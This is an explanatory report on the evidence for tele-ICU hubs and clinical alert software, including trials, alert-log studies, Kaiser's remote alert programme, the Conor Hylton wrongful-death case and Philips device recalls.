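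*Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes* (NCT07293078) is a planned trial that would randomise 1,000 adults entering medical ICUs, starting at two community hospitals in Massachusetts. For half of them, the admitting team would receive a likely diagnosis, alternative diagnoses and treatment suggestions from ChatGPT-5. The main outcome is the number of medical errors in the first seven days, as judged by reviewers who don't know which patients' teams received the AI advice.

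The sponsor planned to start the trial on 31 December 2025, but the registry still listed it as not yet recruiting in May 2026. The main results are not due before the end of 2028, by which time the model will be more than three years old. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the entry, the software would also produce advice for the comparison group but keep it hidden, so the reviewers could check how often it would have helped. However, the same doctors may treat patients in both groups and could apply what they learn from the AI to all of them.

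Death within 90 days is a secondary outcome. If 20% of patients die under standard care, a trial of this size would probably detect a reduction only if the AI lowered mortality to about 13%. One piece of advice at admission is likely to have a far smaller effect.

### No trial of AI inside a tele-ICU

No published trial appears to have randomised an AI tool inside a tele-ICU. All 26 studies that Pscheidl and colleagues reviewed, randomised or not, compared telemedicine with care that had none. A trial of an AI tool would instead have to give both groups a tele-ICU hub and only one group the predictions. In its own tele-ICU, Mayo Clinic is studying a model that reads both images and text, but the study, *A Study Of Vision-Language Model-Driven Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Framework*, is listed as observational.

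The nearest equivalent was a trial in operating theatres, again at Barnes-Jewish Hospital. An anaesthetist and a few colleagues sat in a control room with live data from every operation, automated alerts and machine learning estimates of each patient's risk, and sent advice to the anaesthesia staff in the theatres. Each day, the hospital randomised theatres to receive this support or not. The trial ran from July 2019 to January 2023 and covered 71,927 operations.

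The support made no measurable difference. In both groups, 1.8% of patients died within 30 days. Rates of respiratory failure (3.1% and 3.2%), kidney injury (7.0% and 7.1%) and delirium (32.7% and 32.1%) were also nearly identical.

There are several possible reasons. The control room contacted theatres about alerts in only 6.3% of the supported operations. Its staff could also call about a comparison patient who was in immediate danger, because staying silent would have been unethical, and those calls may have mattered most. Many of the same anaesthetists worked in both groups and may have carried the control room's advice from one to the other. A tele-ICU trial would face all three problems, and randomising whole hospitals would solve only the problem of shared staff.

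An anaesthetist or nurse anaesthetist stays with the patient throughout an operation, so a remote team has less opportunity to notice a problem first than a hub that covers a small ICU at night. The trial is still the best randomised evidence about a remote team that uses live data, alerts and machine learning together, and it should lower expectations.

### Why better care may not change survival

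This example uses invented but plausible numbers to show how an alert's benefit can shrink. Among 1,000 ICU patients, 100 develop sepsis, and 25 of those 100 die.

- The software flags 60 of the 100 patients with sepsis.
- Staff already suspect sepsis in 40 of those 60, so the alert is news for 20.
- Somebody is free to act on 16 of the 20, and treats them earlier.
- Earlier treatment lowers their risk of death from 25% to 22%, which prevents about half a death.

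A trial could easily show that staff treated sepsis sooner in those 16 patients. But if 100 of the 1,000 patients would otherwise die from any cause, the alerts would reduce that number to 99.5, and a trial would need more than five million patients in each group to detect the difference. A hospital might still find a cheap alert worthwhile at that rate, but it could not expect any realistic trial to prove the reduction in deaths.

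Many correct alerts fail at the second step. Staff may have finished the treatment before they acknowledge the alert, as in the Jacksonville experiment on pagers and record systems. Such an alert improves the model's statistics but does not help the patient.

Staffing limits how quickly anyone can act on an alert. In the large ward trial, the nurse manager who received the alerts still had to find somebody to see the patient. In a tele-ICU, an earlier alert doesn't make treatment start sooner if the nurse who has to start it is busy with another patient.

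The benefit of an alert is often limited by the treatments available. Many ICU patients who are about to deteriorate are already on a ventilator, antibiotics and a vasopressor, so a warning that their organs are failing doesn't give the doctor anything new to try. The same is true of patients with severe brain injury after a cardiac arrest. Such patients are easy to identify as high-risk, so a model can score very well by flagging people whom nobody can save. Developers could instead look for patients whose outcome depends on what staff do next, but a record of who died doesn't directly show who those patients were.

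An improved process measure is stronger evidence of benefit when trials support the process itself. Pausing sedation and testing whether patients can breathe unaided has that support, so a hub that makes it happen more often has probably helped patients, even if the hub's own trial is too small to show it. Earlier recognition of deterioration has no such support unless an effective treatment follows.

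Finally, the comparison group may already receive good care. This probably contributed to the results in the St Louis theatres, where senior anaesthetists were close at hand, and in the ACTiVE ventilator trial. TELESCOPE, however, found no measurable improvement in ICUs with fewer specialists, despite 15 accepted recommendations per patient. Two in five patients died in these ICUs, so there was plenty of room for improvement. This result counts against the reasonable argument by advocates of tele-ICUs that such hospitals have more to gain.

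## Observation of working tele-ICUs: alert logs and patient outcomes

TELESCOPE tested weekday video rounds, but many hubs monitor patients continuously and respond to alerts. Nearly all the evidence about this continuous service comes from observing hubs already in operation. Their software logs each alert and how staff responded, and hospital records show deaths and lengths of stay before and after a hub opened.

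### Eighty alerts per patient

Kaur, Panos and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of clinician interaction with alerts to enhance performance*, analysed logs from Philips's eCareManager software at several hospitals in the American health system Avera. The software raised limit alerts when a value crossed a set threshold and trend alerts when it moved away from its recent level.

Patients triggered an average of 79.8 alerts during an ICU stay. The median was 31, and a quarter of patients had 89 or more. From these figures, the quarter of patients with the most alerts must have accounted for at least 59% of the total. Blood pressure accounted for about 45% of the alerts on continuously measured values, and a combined alert for oxygen and breathing rate accounted for another 26%.

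Many of these alerts were repeats. For 86% of patients, the median gap between consecutive alerts about the same measurement was under ten minutes. A blood pressure that crosses its limit every eight minutes, for example, produces seven or eight alerts an hour about one problem.

When hub staff handle an alert in this system, they also choose how long the software must wait before it can raise that alert again. They chose immediate reactivation 47% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of alert, so their choices partly caused the repeats. The log doesn't record why they chose this. They may have wanted to know at once if the pressure fell again, or they may just have clicked the quickest option.

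Staff silenced limit alerts for longer than trend alerts about the same measurement. That makes sense, because once a nurse knows that a patient's pressure is slightly low and the bedside team accepts it, she learns nothing from the next limit alert. Kaur and colleagues suggest customising the limits. Lowering the limit for that one patient seems safer than silencing the alert, since the software will still respond if the pressure drops further.

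The count covers a patient's whole stay. *Prolonged Tele-Critical Care Utilization Is Associated With Improved ICU Outcomes* (Nabian, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports an average stay of 2.8 days in American veterans' hospitals. If Avera's patients stayed that long, each set off about 28 alerts a day. By comparison, Barbara Drew's team at the University of California, San Francisco, reported in 2014 that bedside monitors sounded 187 audible alarms per patient per day across 66 ICU beds. On these rough figures, the hub gets about one alert for every seven bedside alarms, somewhat more than the one in ten that Lilly's team found when it compared the two directly.

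No newer alert count from a working hub seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Recent papers, including one by Mehta and colleagues on a children's ICU, report alert rates, but they calculate them by replaying stored records. A replay cannot capture nurses silencing an alert or setting it to return immediately.

### Many alerts are not yet evidence of harm

The heavy alert burden in these logs is a reason to expect alert fatigue, but a nurse who clears 28 alerts a day for one patient may still notice an important one. To show that fatigue harmed patients, researchers would have to establish that staff respond more slowly as alerts increase and that the delay made patients worse. Kaur and colleagues measured how staff set the reactivation time.

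The gap is much the same elsewhere in intensive care. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* cites a rate of 12 to 16 monitor alarms an hour for nurses in neonatal ICUs. Pump alerts added little to that rate across the unit, but they clustered around particular babies and particular infusions. Earlier research links fatigue to the proportion of repeated alerts, so the paper infers that staff might miss a real error affecting one of those babies. The inference is sensible, but the study did not observe this happening.

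A hub could test this with data it already has, and even a rough test would be more informative than another count of alerts. It would take the alerts that preceded a real deterioration and compare how quickly staff opened the chart after a busy hour and after a quiet one. Busy hours also have more emergencies, so the analysis would need to separate the effect of tired staff paying less attention from the effect of nobody being free.

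### Nurses between the model and the ward

At Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals in Northern California, a remote nurse checks each alert from the Advance Alert Monitor programme before anyone at the hospital receives it. This remote review resembles the work of a tele-ICU hub, but the programme covers patients on general wards and step-down units. Its software does not score ICU patients.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained on 649,418 hospital stays. Every hour, the model estimates each patient's risk of an unplanned move to the ICU or death on the ward within the next 12 hours, and it raises an alert when that risk reaches 8%. A patient at that threshold therefore has about a 92% chance of avoiding both outcomes during those 12 hours.

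Staff can tolerate such uncertain alerts because there is only one new alert a day for every 35 patients. At the rates above, one ICU patient at Avera set off about as many alerts in a day as 1,000 ward patients at Kaiser. Keeping alerts this rare limits sensitivity to 49%, so the wards still need their usual ways of finding sick patients. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) reports that the programme handles about 16,000 alerts a year across all 21 hospitals, or about two per hospital per day.

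In a pilot at two hospitals, clinicians saw the scores on their own screens. Kaiser removed the scores from those screens when it expanded the programme, to limit alert fatigue. The steps are now as follows:

1. The remote nurse receives the alert and reviews the patient's chart.
2. If the chart supports the warning, she calls the hospital's rapid response nurse, and they go over the case together.
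3. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the doctor.
4. The doctor can start a rescue plan, which may include a move to the ICU, or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both.
5. The remote nurse keeps watching the chart to make sure that these steps happen.

Rapid response nurses are on duty day and night and have no regular patients. AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile from the US government's health-care quality agency, reports staffing of 4.2 full-time posts per hospital. The nurse has three hours to assess the patient and consult the doctor, and compliance has stayed above 90%.

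Nineteen hospitals joined the programme in stages between August 2016 and February 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals with the programme to patients who would have set off an alert at hospitals still waiting for it. Kaiser Permanente reports that 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of the alert with the programme and 20.4% without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). AHRQ converts this into three deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients, but it wrongly describes the two pilot hospitals as the group that received the programme, when the main analysis excluded them.

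This was not a randomised trial, because only the first three hospitals launched in random order. Geography and the availability of trainers decided the order of the other 16. The comparison group also included everyone who reached the threshold in the year before the first launch, so its patients came from an earlier period on average. Escobar and colleagues adjusted for trends over time, and the result is still among the strongest for any programme of remote alert review.

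The cause of the benefit is less clear. Patients in the programme went to the ICU less often (17.7% compared with 20.9%, before adjustment), so the programme did not work simply by moving more people into intensive care. Kaiser credits the workflow and cooperation between staff as well as the software. Deaths did not change in the large ward trial where alerts went to a nurse manager. Kaiser's alerts went to a nurse who was free to go to the bedside, which may have mattered more than the quality of the prediction.

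The programme is still running. Kaiser Permanente's *A model of excellence* (2025) reports that all 21 hospitals have had it since 2019 and that Kaiser ranks the hospitals on it, but gives no new figures on deaths. No published analysis appears to follow mortality past February 2019. The benefit would probably be smaller in an ICU, as with other ward programmes.

### Comparing outcomes without randomisation

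Suppose 15% of an ICU's patients died in the year before a tele-ICU hub opened and 13% in the year after. A before-and-after study attributes the whole difference to the hub, even though the hospital may also have hired more nurses that year or begun to admit healthier patients, and the death rate may already have been falling.

An interrupted time series deals with the last of these problems. Researchers measure the death rate every month for several years and fit two lines, one before the launch and one after:

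deaths = b0 + b1 × (months since the study began) + b2 × (0 before the launch, 1 after) + b3 × (months since the launch)

Here b1 is the trend before the hub opens, b2 is negative if deaths drop suddenly when it opens, and b3 is the change in the trend afterwards. The method accounts for a steady improvement already under way, but it cannot separate the hub's effect from that of another change in the same month.

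A matched study adds a comparison with similar hospitals that never got a hub. If mortality fell from 15% to 13% in the hospital with a hub and from 15% to 14% in a similar hospital without one, the hub's estimated effect is a reduction of one percentage point instead of two. This estimate assumes that mortality was following the same trend in both hospitals beforehand, which researchers can check, and that no other reform reached only one of them, which is harder to establish.

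Nabian and colleagues cite a national study of tele-ICUs that used American data from the 2000s. It found a small improvement on average, but deaths fell significantly in only 12% of the hospitals that adopted a tele-ICU. There was no clear change in 81%, and deaths rose in 6%. The hospitals that improved tended to be large and urban, although the main purpose of tele-ICUs is to bring specialists to places that have none.

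### What else changed at the same time

Showa University in Tokyo opened a tele-ICU hub in April 2018, which uses eCareManager and covers 60 beds in three units. An intensivist and specially trained nurses staff the hub, with up to 50 patients per nurse. They advise the bedside doctors but do not write orders. *Effectiveness and Cost Analysis of Implementation of Tele-ICU* (Kikuyama, Ohbe and colleagues, 2026) is an interrupted time series analysis of 26,684 patients admitted between April 2014 and March 2022.

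Hospital deaths dropped by 2.6 percentage points at the launch (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.1). The trend then worsened by 0.67 points a year compared with the trend before. At that rate, the initial gain disappears after 3.9 years, almost exactly when the data end, and the average gain over the four years is about 1.3 points. (The formula printed in the paper counts the last term from the start of the study, but the results fit the raw figures much better if it runs from the launch.)

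The pandemic may explain the later rise. When Kikuyama and colleagues excluded data from after March 2020, the drop at the launch was 1.8 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 3.5, and the trend afterwards hardly changed. A drop of that size is still worthwhile, but chance could account for much of it.

The results for the three units are harder to reconcile with the idea of remote expertise:

| Unit | Location | Intensivist staffing | Change in hospital deaths at launch (95% confidence interval) |
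|---|---|---|---|
| General ICU, 38 beds | Same hospital as the hub | High | −3.6 points (−5.2 to −2.0) |
| Emergency intermediate care, 7 beds | Same hospital as the hub | Low | −0.4 points (−3.8 to 3.0) |
| Toyosu ICU, 15 beds | 15 km away | Low | −0.3 points (−5.9 to 5.3) |

The clear improvement was in the unit that already had plenty of intensivists and shared a building complex with the hub. The interval for Toyosu is wide enough to include a large benefit, partly because the unit had only 1,302 patients before the launch and 3,882 after. Because its patient numbers roughly tripled, Toyosu also changed in ways unrelated to the video link.

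Hub doctors at Showa also had full authority over bed placement and transfers to the university hospital's ICU. The launch could therefore have changed both which patients were in each unit and how well staff treated them. Across the three units, the share of patients who received oxygen on the day of admission rose from 23% to 43%. Kikuyama and colleagues adjusted for this and many other factors, but they relied on billing records, which contain no blood pressures or laboratory results.

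The reported saving of 221,000 yen (about $1,480) per patient is weaker than the result for deaths, because it was no longer statistically significant when the pandemic years were excluded. The calculation also uses national fee schedule prices for each patient's treatment, so it does not seem to include the cost of running the hub.

Cleveland Clinic's results look better still. In a retrospective study of 153,987 patients at nine of its hospitals, the odds of death within 30 days were 18% lower with the tele-ICU (95% confidence interval 13% to 23%) and ICU stays were 1.6 days shorter, according to The Hospitalist. The data begin in January 2010, but Cleveland Clinic did not start building its tele-ICU until 2014, so the comparison group must include all the patients from the first four years. Any improvement in intensive care after that counts in the tele-ICU's favour. The large sample narrows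 the confidence interval but does not reduce this bias.

Nabian and colleagues asked whether hospitals did better the longer they had used a tele-ICU. They studied 193,367 ICU stays between 2012 and 2019 at 35 US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. For each hospital, they divided the number of deaths by the number a statistical model predicted from the patients' condition on the first day. A hospital with eight deaths where the model predicted ten would have a ratio of 0.8.

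The ratio tended to fall with each year of use, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The paper then split the data at every cut-off from one to seven years. With a cut-off of four years, the ratio was 13% lower among longer users, which could have been chance (p = 0.10). With five years it was 18% lower (p = 0.04), and cut-offs of six and seven years gave similar results. Two p-values on either side of 0.05 cannot show that deaths fell significantly between the fourth and fifth years, as the paper concludes. The p-value of 0.04 is also weak evidence because the paper tried seven cut-offs.

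Only hospitals that joined by 2014 could pass five years in the programme before the study ended. The programme grew from 12 hospitals in 2012 to 35 in 2019, so the comparison partly reflects differences between early volunteers and later joiners, and between later and earlier years. Every hospital in the study had a tele-ICU, so the study can't show how deaths would have changed without one. Nabian and colleagues suggest that bedside staff take years to trust a hub, which may well be true, but they also cite a meta-analysis that found no link between how long a tele-ICU had been in place and ICU deaths.

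Length of stay improved more consistently. Relative to expected levels, it was 8% shorter after four years of use than earlier (p = 0.03). Ventilator use had no clear relation to a hospital's time in the programme, and the paper is inconsistent about whether ventilator use rose or fell overall. Philips paid for the study, employs three of its nine authors and supplied both the tele-ICU software and the prediction models.

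### Who receives the service, and who gets counted

Researchers in Brazil studied nearly the same tele-ICU service with and without randomisation, which allows an unusually direct check on observational results. During 2020, intensivists in São Paulo held weekday video rounds with public ICUs that lacked a daily on-site specialist. Midega, Hohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Tele-Intensive Care Units on the Clinical Outcomes*, analysed 1,680 of the COVID-19 patients in 16 of these units. At least four of the paper's authors also worked on the randomised trial, TELESCOPE.

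All the units had the service, so Midega and colleagues compared patients by "coverage", the number of rounds in which a patient was discussed divided by the patient's days in the ICU. Among patients with coverage of at least 50%, 46.3% died in the ICU, compared with 50.1% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjustment, higher coverage was associated with about half the odds of death (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.99).

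TELESCOPE found that similar rounds had no clear effect on deaths. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the pandemic population differed and a confidence interval that nearly reaches 1 is compatible with a small benefit. But the way the study measured coverage is a good reason to trust TELESCOPE more.

There were no rounds at weekends. A patient who arrived on Monday and went to a ward on Friday could have coverage of 100%, while one who stayed three weeks could not exceed 71%. Patients who recover quickly therefore tend to have high coverage whether or not the rounds help them. A patient who arrived on Friday evening and died on Sunday would not have entered the database, since entry required at least one round. Bedside teams may also have missed rounds on their most difficult days.

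Length of stay shows how strong this distortion can be. In the adjusted model, full coverage was associated with a stay 83% shorter than no coverage, which is a larger reduction than doctors working by video can achieve. Length of stay is the denominator of the coverage fraction, so coverage necessarily falls as stays get longer.

Midega and colleagues also measured how often each ICU as a whole held rounds. This is the fairer comparison because it depends much less on how long any one patient stayed. Units with more rounds had lower mortality before adjustment (44.3% compared with 52.5%), but their patients were less ill, and the association disappeared after adjustment. The result is consistent with TELESCOPE.

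Some observational studies find no benefit either. Graves, Krings and colleagues (2024), in *Telemedicine critical care availability and outcomes among mechanically ventilated patients*, compared 318 hospitals in four American states in 2018. Of 66,522 adults on ventilators for acute respiratory failure, 30% were in a hospital with tele-critical care. These patients' adjusted odds of death were 0.94 times those of the other patients, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.05. Time on the ventilator and rates of reintubation and tracheostomy (an opening in the neck for a breathing tube) hardly differed between the two groups.

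All the data come from one year, so improvements over time cannot inflate the apparent benefit. The researchers identified hospitals with the service from the same survey that gives the coverage figures for American ICU beds. However, they did not know whether hub staff ever looked at a given patient. If the service covered half the ventilated patients in those hospitals, a real benefit would look about half as large. The interval is compatible with a moderate effect, but the data show no sign of the 18% reduction at Cleveland Clinic.

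Hospitals may also buy a tele-ICU after a bad year. Suppose an ICU can expect 50 deaths a year. By chance, it will have 60 or more in roughly one year out of eleven. If it adds a tele-ICU after a year with 60 deaths, the number will most likely return to about 50 the next year, and a before-and-after study will report a fall of one-sixth. Becker and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of telemedicine ICU intervention on care standardization and patient outcomes*, cite their own review, which found the largest gains in ICUs whose death rates had been high for their patients' level of illness. Such ICUs do have more room to improve, but a return to the average would produce the same pattern.

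### When the hub has more authority

*Managed Critical Care*, the analysis of American hospitals that described three levels of authority, appears to show that hubs able to order treatment at once do less good than those that have to telephone first, the opposite of what one would expect. Patients for whom the hub could act beyond emergencies had 25% higher adjusted odds of dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 17% to 33%) and 13% higher odds of returning to the ICU.

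The paper's explanation is that bedside doctors give the hub more authority over patients who are getting worse. The analysis adjusted for a severity score from admission, which cannot reflect later deterioration. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the main comparison left out the 12,127 patients whose level of authority changed during their stay. Doctors widening the hub's authority as illness progressed would have been most visible in those patients.

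Differences between hospitals may matter as much. If small hospitals without intensivists routinely grant full authority, their patients' outcomes will also reflect other features of those hospitals. The model did not adjust for hospital type. It did adjust for length of stay and readmission, which happen after the doctor has chosen the level of authority and may partly result from that choice.

So the higher odds of death are poor evidence that giving hubs authority to make decisions harms patients, and equally poor evidence for the paper's conclusion that greater remote involvement does no harm. The paper also cites a 2021 systematic review that, by contrast, found fewer ICU deaths where hubs could make decisions than where they only advised, but little difference in hospital deaths. This comparison is uncertain too, because hospitals that let a hub make decisions probably differ in other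 ways from those that don't.

A better study would use the hub's timestamps to compare how long treatment took when the hub could order it and when the hub needed permission. It would compare patients with the same sudden problem, such as falling blood pressure. If the authority to order treatment makes no difference to the delay, it is unlikely to make much difference to survival.

### Software, staff and reforms that arrive together

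Besides installing cameras, hospitals that open a tele-ICU usually write common protocols, check whether staff follow them, and often add nurses. *Multicenter Study of ICU Telemedicine Reengineering* describes an earlier programme in which deaths and lengths of stay fell, and attributes part of the improvement to better adherence to best practice and faster responses. Becker and colleagues list other features associated with better results, including a review of each new patient within an hour of arrival, quick attention to alerts and laboratory results, and rounds involving several professions.

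Most of those changes could happen without a hub. If a hospital starts ventilating patients with smaller breaths on the same day as it adopts a tele-ICU, fewer ventilated patients may die, and that benefit is real. But another hospital that buys the same software without adopting the ventilation protocol should not expect the same benefit. The favourable studies can still be right about what happened to patients, but they don't show which of the bundled changes to copy.

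The observational studies may also show better results because continuous monitoring is more effective than the weekday rounds in TELESCOPE. The Brazilian studies suggest that this is not the whole explanation, because the service was nearly the same in both and the observational result was still more favourable. Graves and colleagues also found no clear benefit in hospitals with tele-critical care, though their data do not distinguish continuous monitoring from other kinds.

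None of these studies separates the effect of the software from the effect of the staff. Showa started the software and the staffed hub in the same month. All the veterans' hospitals used eCareManager with a remote team throughout. The Brazilian programme consisted of doctors on video, and its description includes no alert software. Kaiser introduced the prediction model together with remote nurses, dedicated rapid response nurses and better access to palliative care.

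A hub that already has its staff in place could isolate the effect of a new alert by switching it on in some hospitals before others, in random order, and changing nothing else. Kaiser's staggered launch came close to this design, but each hospital received the whole programme at once.

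## Patient deaths, device failures and their investigations

Investigations of single deaths and faulty devices can show how a patient's care broke down, which average death rates across thousands of patients don't. Most of the detail reaches the public through lawsuits, in which one side is making a case. The most widely reported recent death in a tele-ICU is that of Conor Hylton, a 26-year-old dental student in Connecticut.

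### The death of Conor Hylton

On 14 August 2024, Hylton went to the emergency department at the Milford campus of Bridgeport Hospital with severe stomach pain after days of vomiting. Staff diagnosed pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas), dehydration, too much acid in the blood, and alcohol withdrawal. The hospital belongs to Yale New Haven Health, whose hub monitors ICU patients from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m., according to the health system's *Now in a new location, Tele-ICU team marks 10 years of growth*.

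The times below come mostly from the family's complaint and the documents filed with it, as reported in Law&Crime's *'No on-site doctor'* and in Medical Brief's *US hospital sued after man dies under ICU telehealth care*, which summarises a CNN report.

- About 11 a.m.: the hospital admitted Hylton.
- Evening: his blood pressure fell, his heart raced, and he became agitated and restless despite a sedative.
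- 12:38 a.m.: staff moved him to the ICU, which had no intensivist in the building.
- About 4:30 a.m.: he slid down in bed, stopped responding, seemed to have a seizure and vomited. His heart slowed, and staff called an emergency.
- After 5 a.m.: staff were trying to resuscitate him. The doctor directing them was on a wall screen, speaking from the hub 12 miles away, as Lukyanova (2026), in *Death by Telehealth*, describes.
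- 6:11 a.m.: the doctor on the screen asked whether the family was there. According to the complaint, a remote clinician pronounced Hylton dead by video.

Connecticut's Department of Public Health investigated. Mint's *Family of Conor Hylton, dental student who died* gives 19 May 2025 as the date when it completed its survey, which found the hospital "not in substantial compliance" with the law on standards of patient care. The findings came out that July. Press accounts take them largely from the lawsuit, so the family's lawyers have influenced which findings are widely known. The department reportedly found that:

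- the hospital had failed to ensure that Hylton received good medical care
- nurses had not made the assessments a doctor had ordered
- staff had not communicated his needs effectively
- intubation was late, partly because no doctor was there in person.

An emergency department doctor came to help with the breathing tube but did not know where the ICU was and had to ask. This caused a ten-minute delay, which the state's investigation confirmed, according to DrBicuspid's *Dental student’s death triggers lawsuit*.

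The missing assessments included CIWA, a bedside score for alcohol withdrawal based on signs such as tremor, sweating and agitation. Staff had scored Hylton several times before he moved to the ICU but not afterwards. Agitation can also come from pain, low oxygen or failing circulation, and a sedative may calm the patient without treating the cause.

Hylton's parents sued Yale New Haven Health and its medical group in Bridgeport Superior Court on 31 March 2026, according to *Patient Dies in Telehealth ICU With No Doctors Present*. They allege that a hospitalist was on duty but never saw their son, so no doctor in the building assessed him for almost four hours after he entered the ICU. They also allege that the ICU nurse contacted the hub only for sedation orders, and that nobody told the family about the transfer or the absence of an intensivist. Their lawyer says they would have asked to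 move him to a nearby hospital that had an intensivist.

Reports do not always separate findings from allegations. Medical Brief attributes the phrase "extremely poor communication" to the state's investigation, while Law&Crime quotes it as the family's charge. The state did criticise communication, but in milder words. A finding of poor care also does not establish that better care would have saved Hylton, since pancreatitis can kill even when treated promptly. The family would have to prove in court that poor care caused the death.

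Yale New Haven Health says it is committed to safe, high-quality care and cannot comment on pending litigation. Its general statement about its tele-ICU describes a remote team working with "on‑site nurses, physicians and ICU intensivists", but no intensivist was on site that night. The health system declined to say whether that was usual at Milford or what the remote doctor's duties were. The case was still before the court in mid-July 2026 and the allegations were unproven, according to Diario Libre's *Murió en UCI atendido por un médico remoto; familia demanda al hospital* (2026). No verdict or settlement appears to have followed.

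### Whether software played a part

None of these reports mentions alert software in Hylton's care. Yale New Haven Health uses eCART, a program that identifies patients at risk of deterioration, but it names only two hospitals where its tele-ICU nurses work with the program, neither of them Hylton's. The case is therefore evidence about staffing and escalation (how staff get help when a patient worsens), not about AI.

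It is unclear whether an alert would have saved Hylton. Staff had already moved him to intensive care because he was deteriorating, and his nurse was already in touch with the hub. A risk score might have persuaded someone to examine him sooner, or it might have been one more message about a patient everyone knew was ill. Software would also have had less data to use, because nobody was recording the withdrawal scores and, the family alleges, the nurse wrote up the change in his mental state only later.

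A nurse or the hospitalist could have called Hylton's family from inside the building before his heart stopped, and hospital policy reportedly required it. An essay in CLOSLER, a site for clinicians, therefore goes too far in arguing that the failure to call was a predictable result of "practicing critical care from a screen". Remote cover may still have contributed, if each person thought that keeping the family informed was someone else's job.

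Missed checks also happen without a tele-ICU. Connecticut's health department investigated a death in April 2024 at Middlesex Hospital, where staff had not monitored abnormal vital signs or made the 15-minute checks required for a patient in restraints. Becker's Hospital Review's *Connecticut hospital takes action in wake of patient death* reports that an on-site employee assigned to watch the patient admitted to recording observations without verifying them. Physical presence alone therefore does not guarantee that checks are done.

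### The dispute over night staffing

Hylton's parents claim that the tele-ICU model raises profits by letting the hospital take more patients with fewer intensivists, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Yale New Haven Health hospital's tele-ICU model highlighted in wrongful death lawsuit*. Keith Corl, the intensivist who objects to replacing night staff with a doctor on a screen, told McHugh that tele-ICUs began as an answer to the shortage of doctors in rural America and have become a way for hospitals to maximise profits. Semuels (2026), in *Inside the Troubling Rise of TeleICUs*, also connects their growth to hospitals' struggles with costs.

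The usual defence of tele-ICUs is that many hospitals have no intensivist to replace. Leah Binder, head of the Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that campaigns for better hospital care, told KFF Health News that having critical care doctors on site is the gold standard. She said this isn't always possible, particularly in rural areas, and ranked a virtual service second. In an email quoted in RadarOnline's *'Fake ICU' Horror* (2026), the Connecticut Hospital Association said that a tele-ICU adds expert oversight and does not replace bedside care.

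Small ICUs find night cover hard because it takes many hours of a doctor's time for few patients. Keeping one doctor in the unit from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. takes 4,380 hours a year, or more than two full-time posts before holidays and sickness. In a ten-bed unit, that doctor looks after at most ten patients, while a tele-ICU hub can spread the cost over 100 or more.

The Hospitalist estimates that a tele-ICU hub's software, IT and overhead cost $10,000 to $20,000 per bed each year, about a fifth of the price of installation. This excludes pay for the hub's doctors and nurses. The American Medical Association's *Telehealth scenario* cites studies in which tele-ICUs cut costs by $2,600 to $3,000 per patient. But TechTarget's *In a challenging financial landscape, health systems adjust virtual care programs* reports that Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire decided to close its tele-ICU and remote emergency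 service because it could not sustain the cost. The closures affected 13 facilities. A hospital may save money by hiring fewer doctors while the organisation that runs the hub loses money.

What hospitals would do without the hub matters more for safety than whether they are saving money. A doctor on a screen adds to the care at a remote hospital that would otherwise have no specialist at night. If the hospital could have hired someone or sent the patient elsewhere, the remote doctor is replacing that option. Milford seems closer to this second situation because there are larger hospitals nearby, though nobody outside the health system knows how hard it had tried to recruit.

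The dispute also confuses having an intensivist with having people who can examine a deteriorating patient and insert a breathing tube. A hospital that can't find an intensivist may still be able to arrange the latter. Corl's complaint is partly about nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who are easier to recruit than intensivists. Milford had a hospitalist and an emergency doctor on duty but, if the allegations are right, neither came until Hylton had collapsed.

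Jeremy Kahn, who studies telemedicine at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks it would be rare for an ICU to use a remote doctor in place of anyone at the hospital. Kahn also calls the professional guidelines on setting up a tele-ICU "pretty vague". Arthur Caplan, an ethicist at New York University, points out that there is no national training or certification standard for the remote staff. (Medical Brief reports both views.)

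### Official action since the lawsuit

The case does not appear to have led to any state or federal law on tele-ICU staffing. The family says the state conducted the investigation jointly with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

Two recent state measures deal with related questions outside the ICU. Oregon now requires urgent care centres to disclose whether they offer telemedicine, according to The National Law Review's *Trending in Telehealth* (2026). If illness or an emergency leaves a centre without a clinician on site, it may stay open temporarily with a remote one, but must tell patients at the first point of contact. A similar rule for ICUs would address the Hylton family's complaint about consent, although a confused patient can't do much with the information unless a relative hears it too. In Ohio, a bill that would require physician-led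 emergency care advanced in November 2026, according to the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP, 2026), but nothing connects the bill to the Hylton case.

### Ventilators that stop and alerts that never arrive

In 2022 Philips recalled its V60 and V60 Plus ventilators, which mostly support patients through a mask. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. One electrical circuit powered both the ventilator and its alarm, so a fault in it could shut the ventilator down, in some cases without any alarm. The recall notice listed one death and four injuries. Until a repair was available, hospitals had to rely on separate monitoring and keep another means of ventilation nearby.

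At a tele-ICU hub, that fault would be hard to tell from a lost connection, because the ventilator's data would stop without an alarm. A separate oximeter that sent its readings by another route would show the patient's oxygen falling, but this would help only if somebody in the room could ventilate by hand.

Another Philips recall involved a service that monitors heart patients at home and resembles a tele-ICU hub in structure. Patients wear a sensor, software sorts the recordings, and technicians at a monitoring centre review the serious ones and notify the doctor. Because the software was misconfigured, some dangerous heart rhythms recorded between July 2022 and July 2024 never reached the technicians. The FDA's notice listed 109 injuries and two deaths. Philips corrected the configuration, and doctors had to review affected patients' reports again.

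The sensors had worked and the technicians had done nothing wrong. The fault could last two years because staff who receive no alert cannot tell whether the patient is well or the alert failed to arrive. A hub could catch such faults by sending test events through the whole chain and checking that each one appears on somebody's screen. By contrast, a person who is watching can see frozen pressure curves, which engineers produced in bench tests of remote ventilator control.

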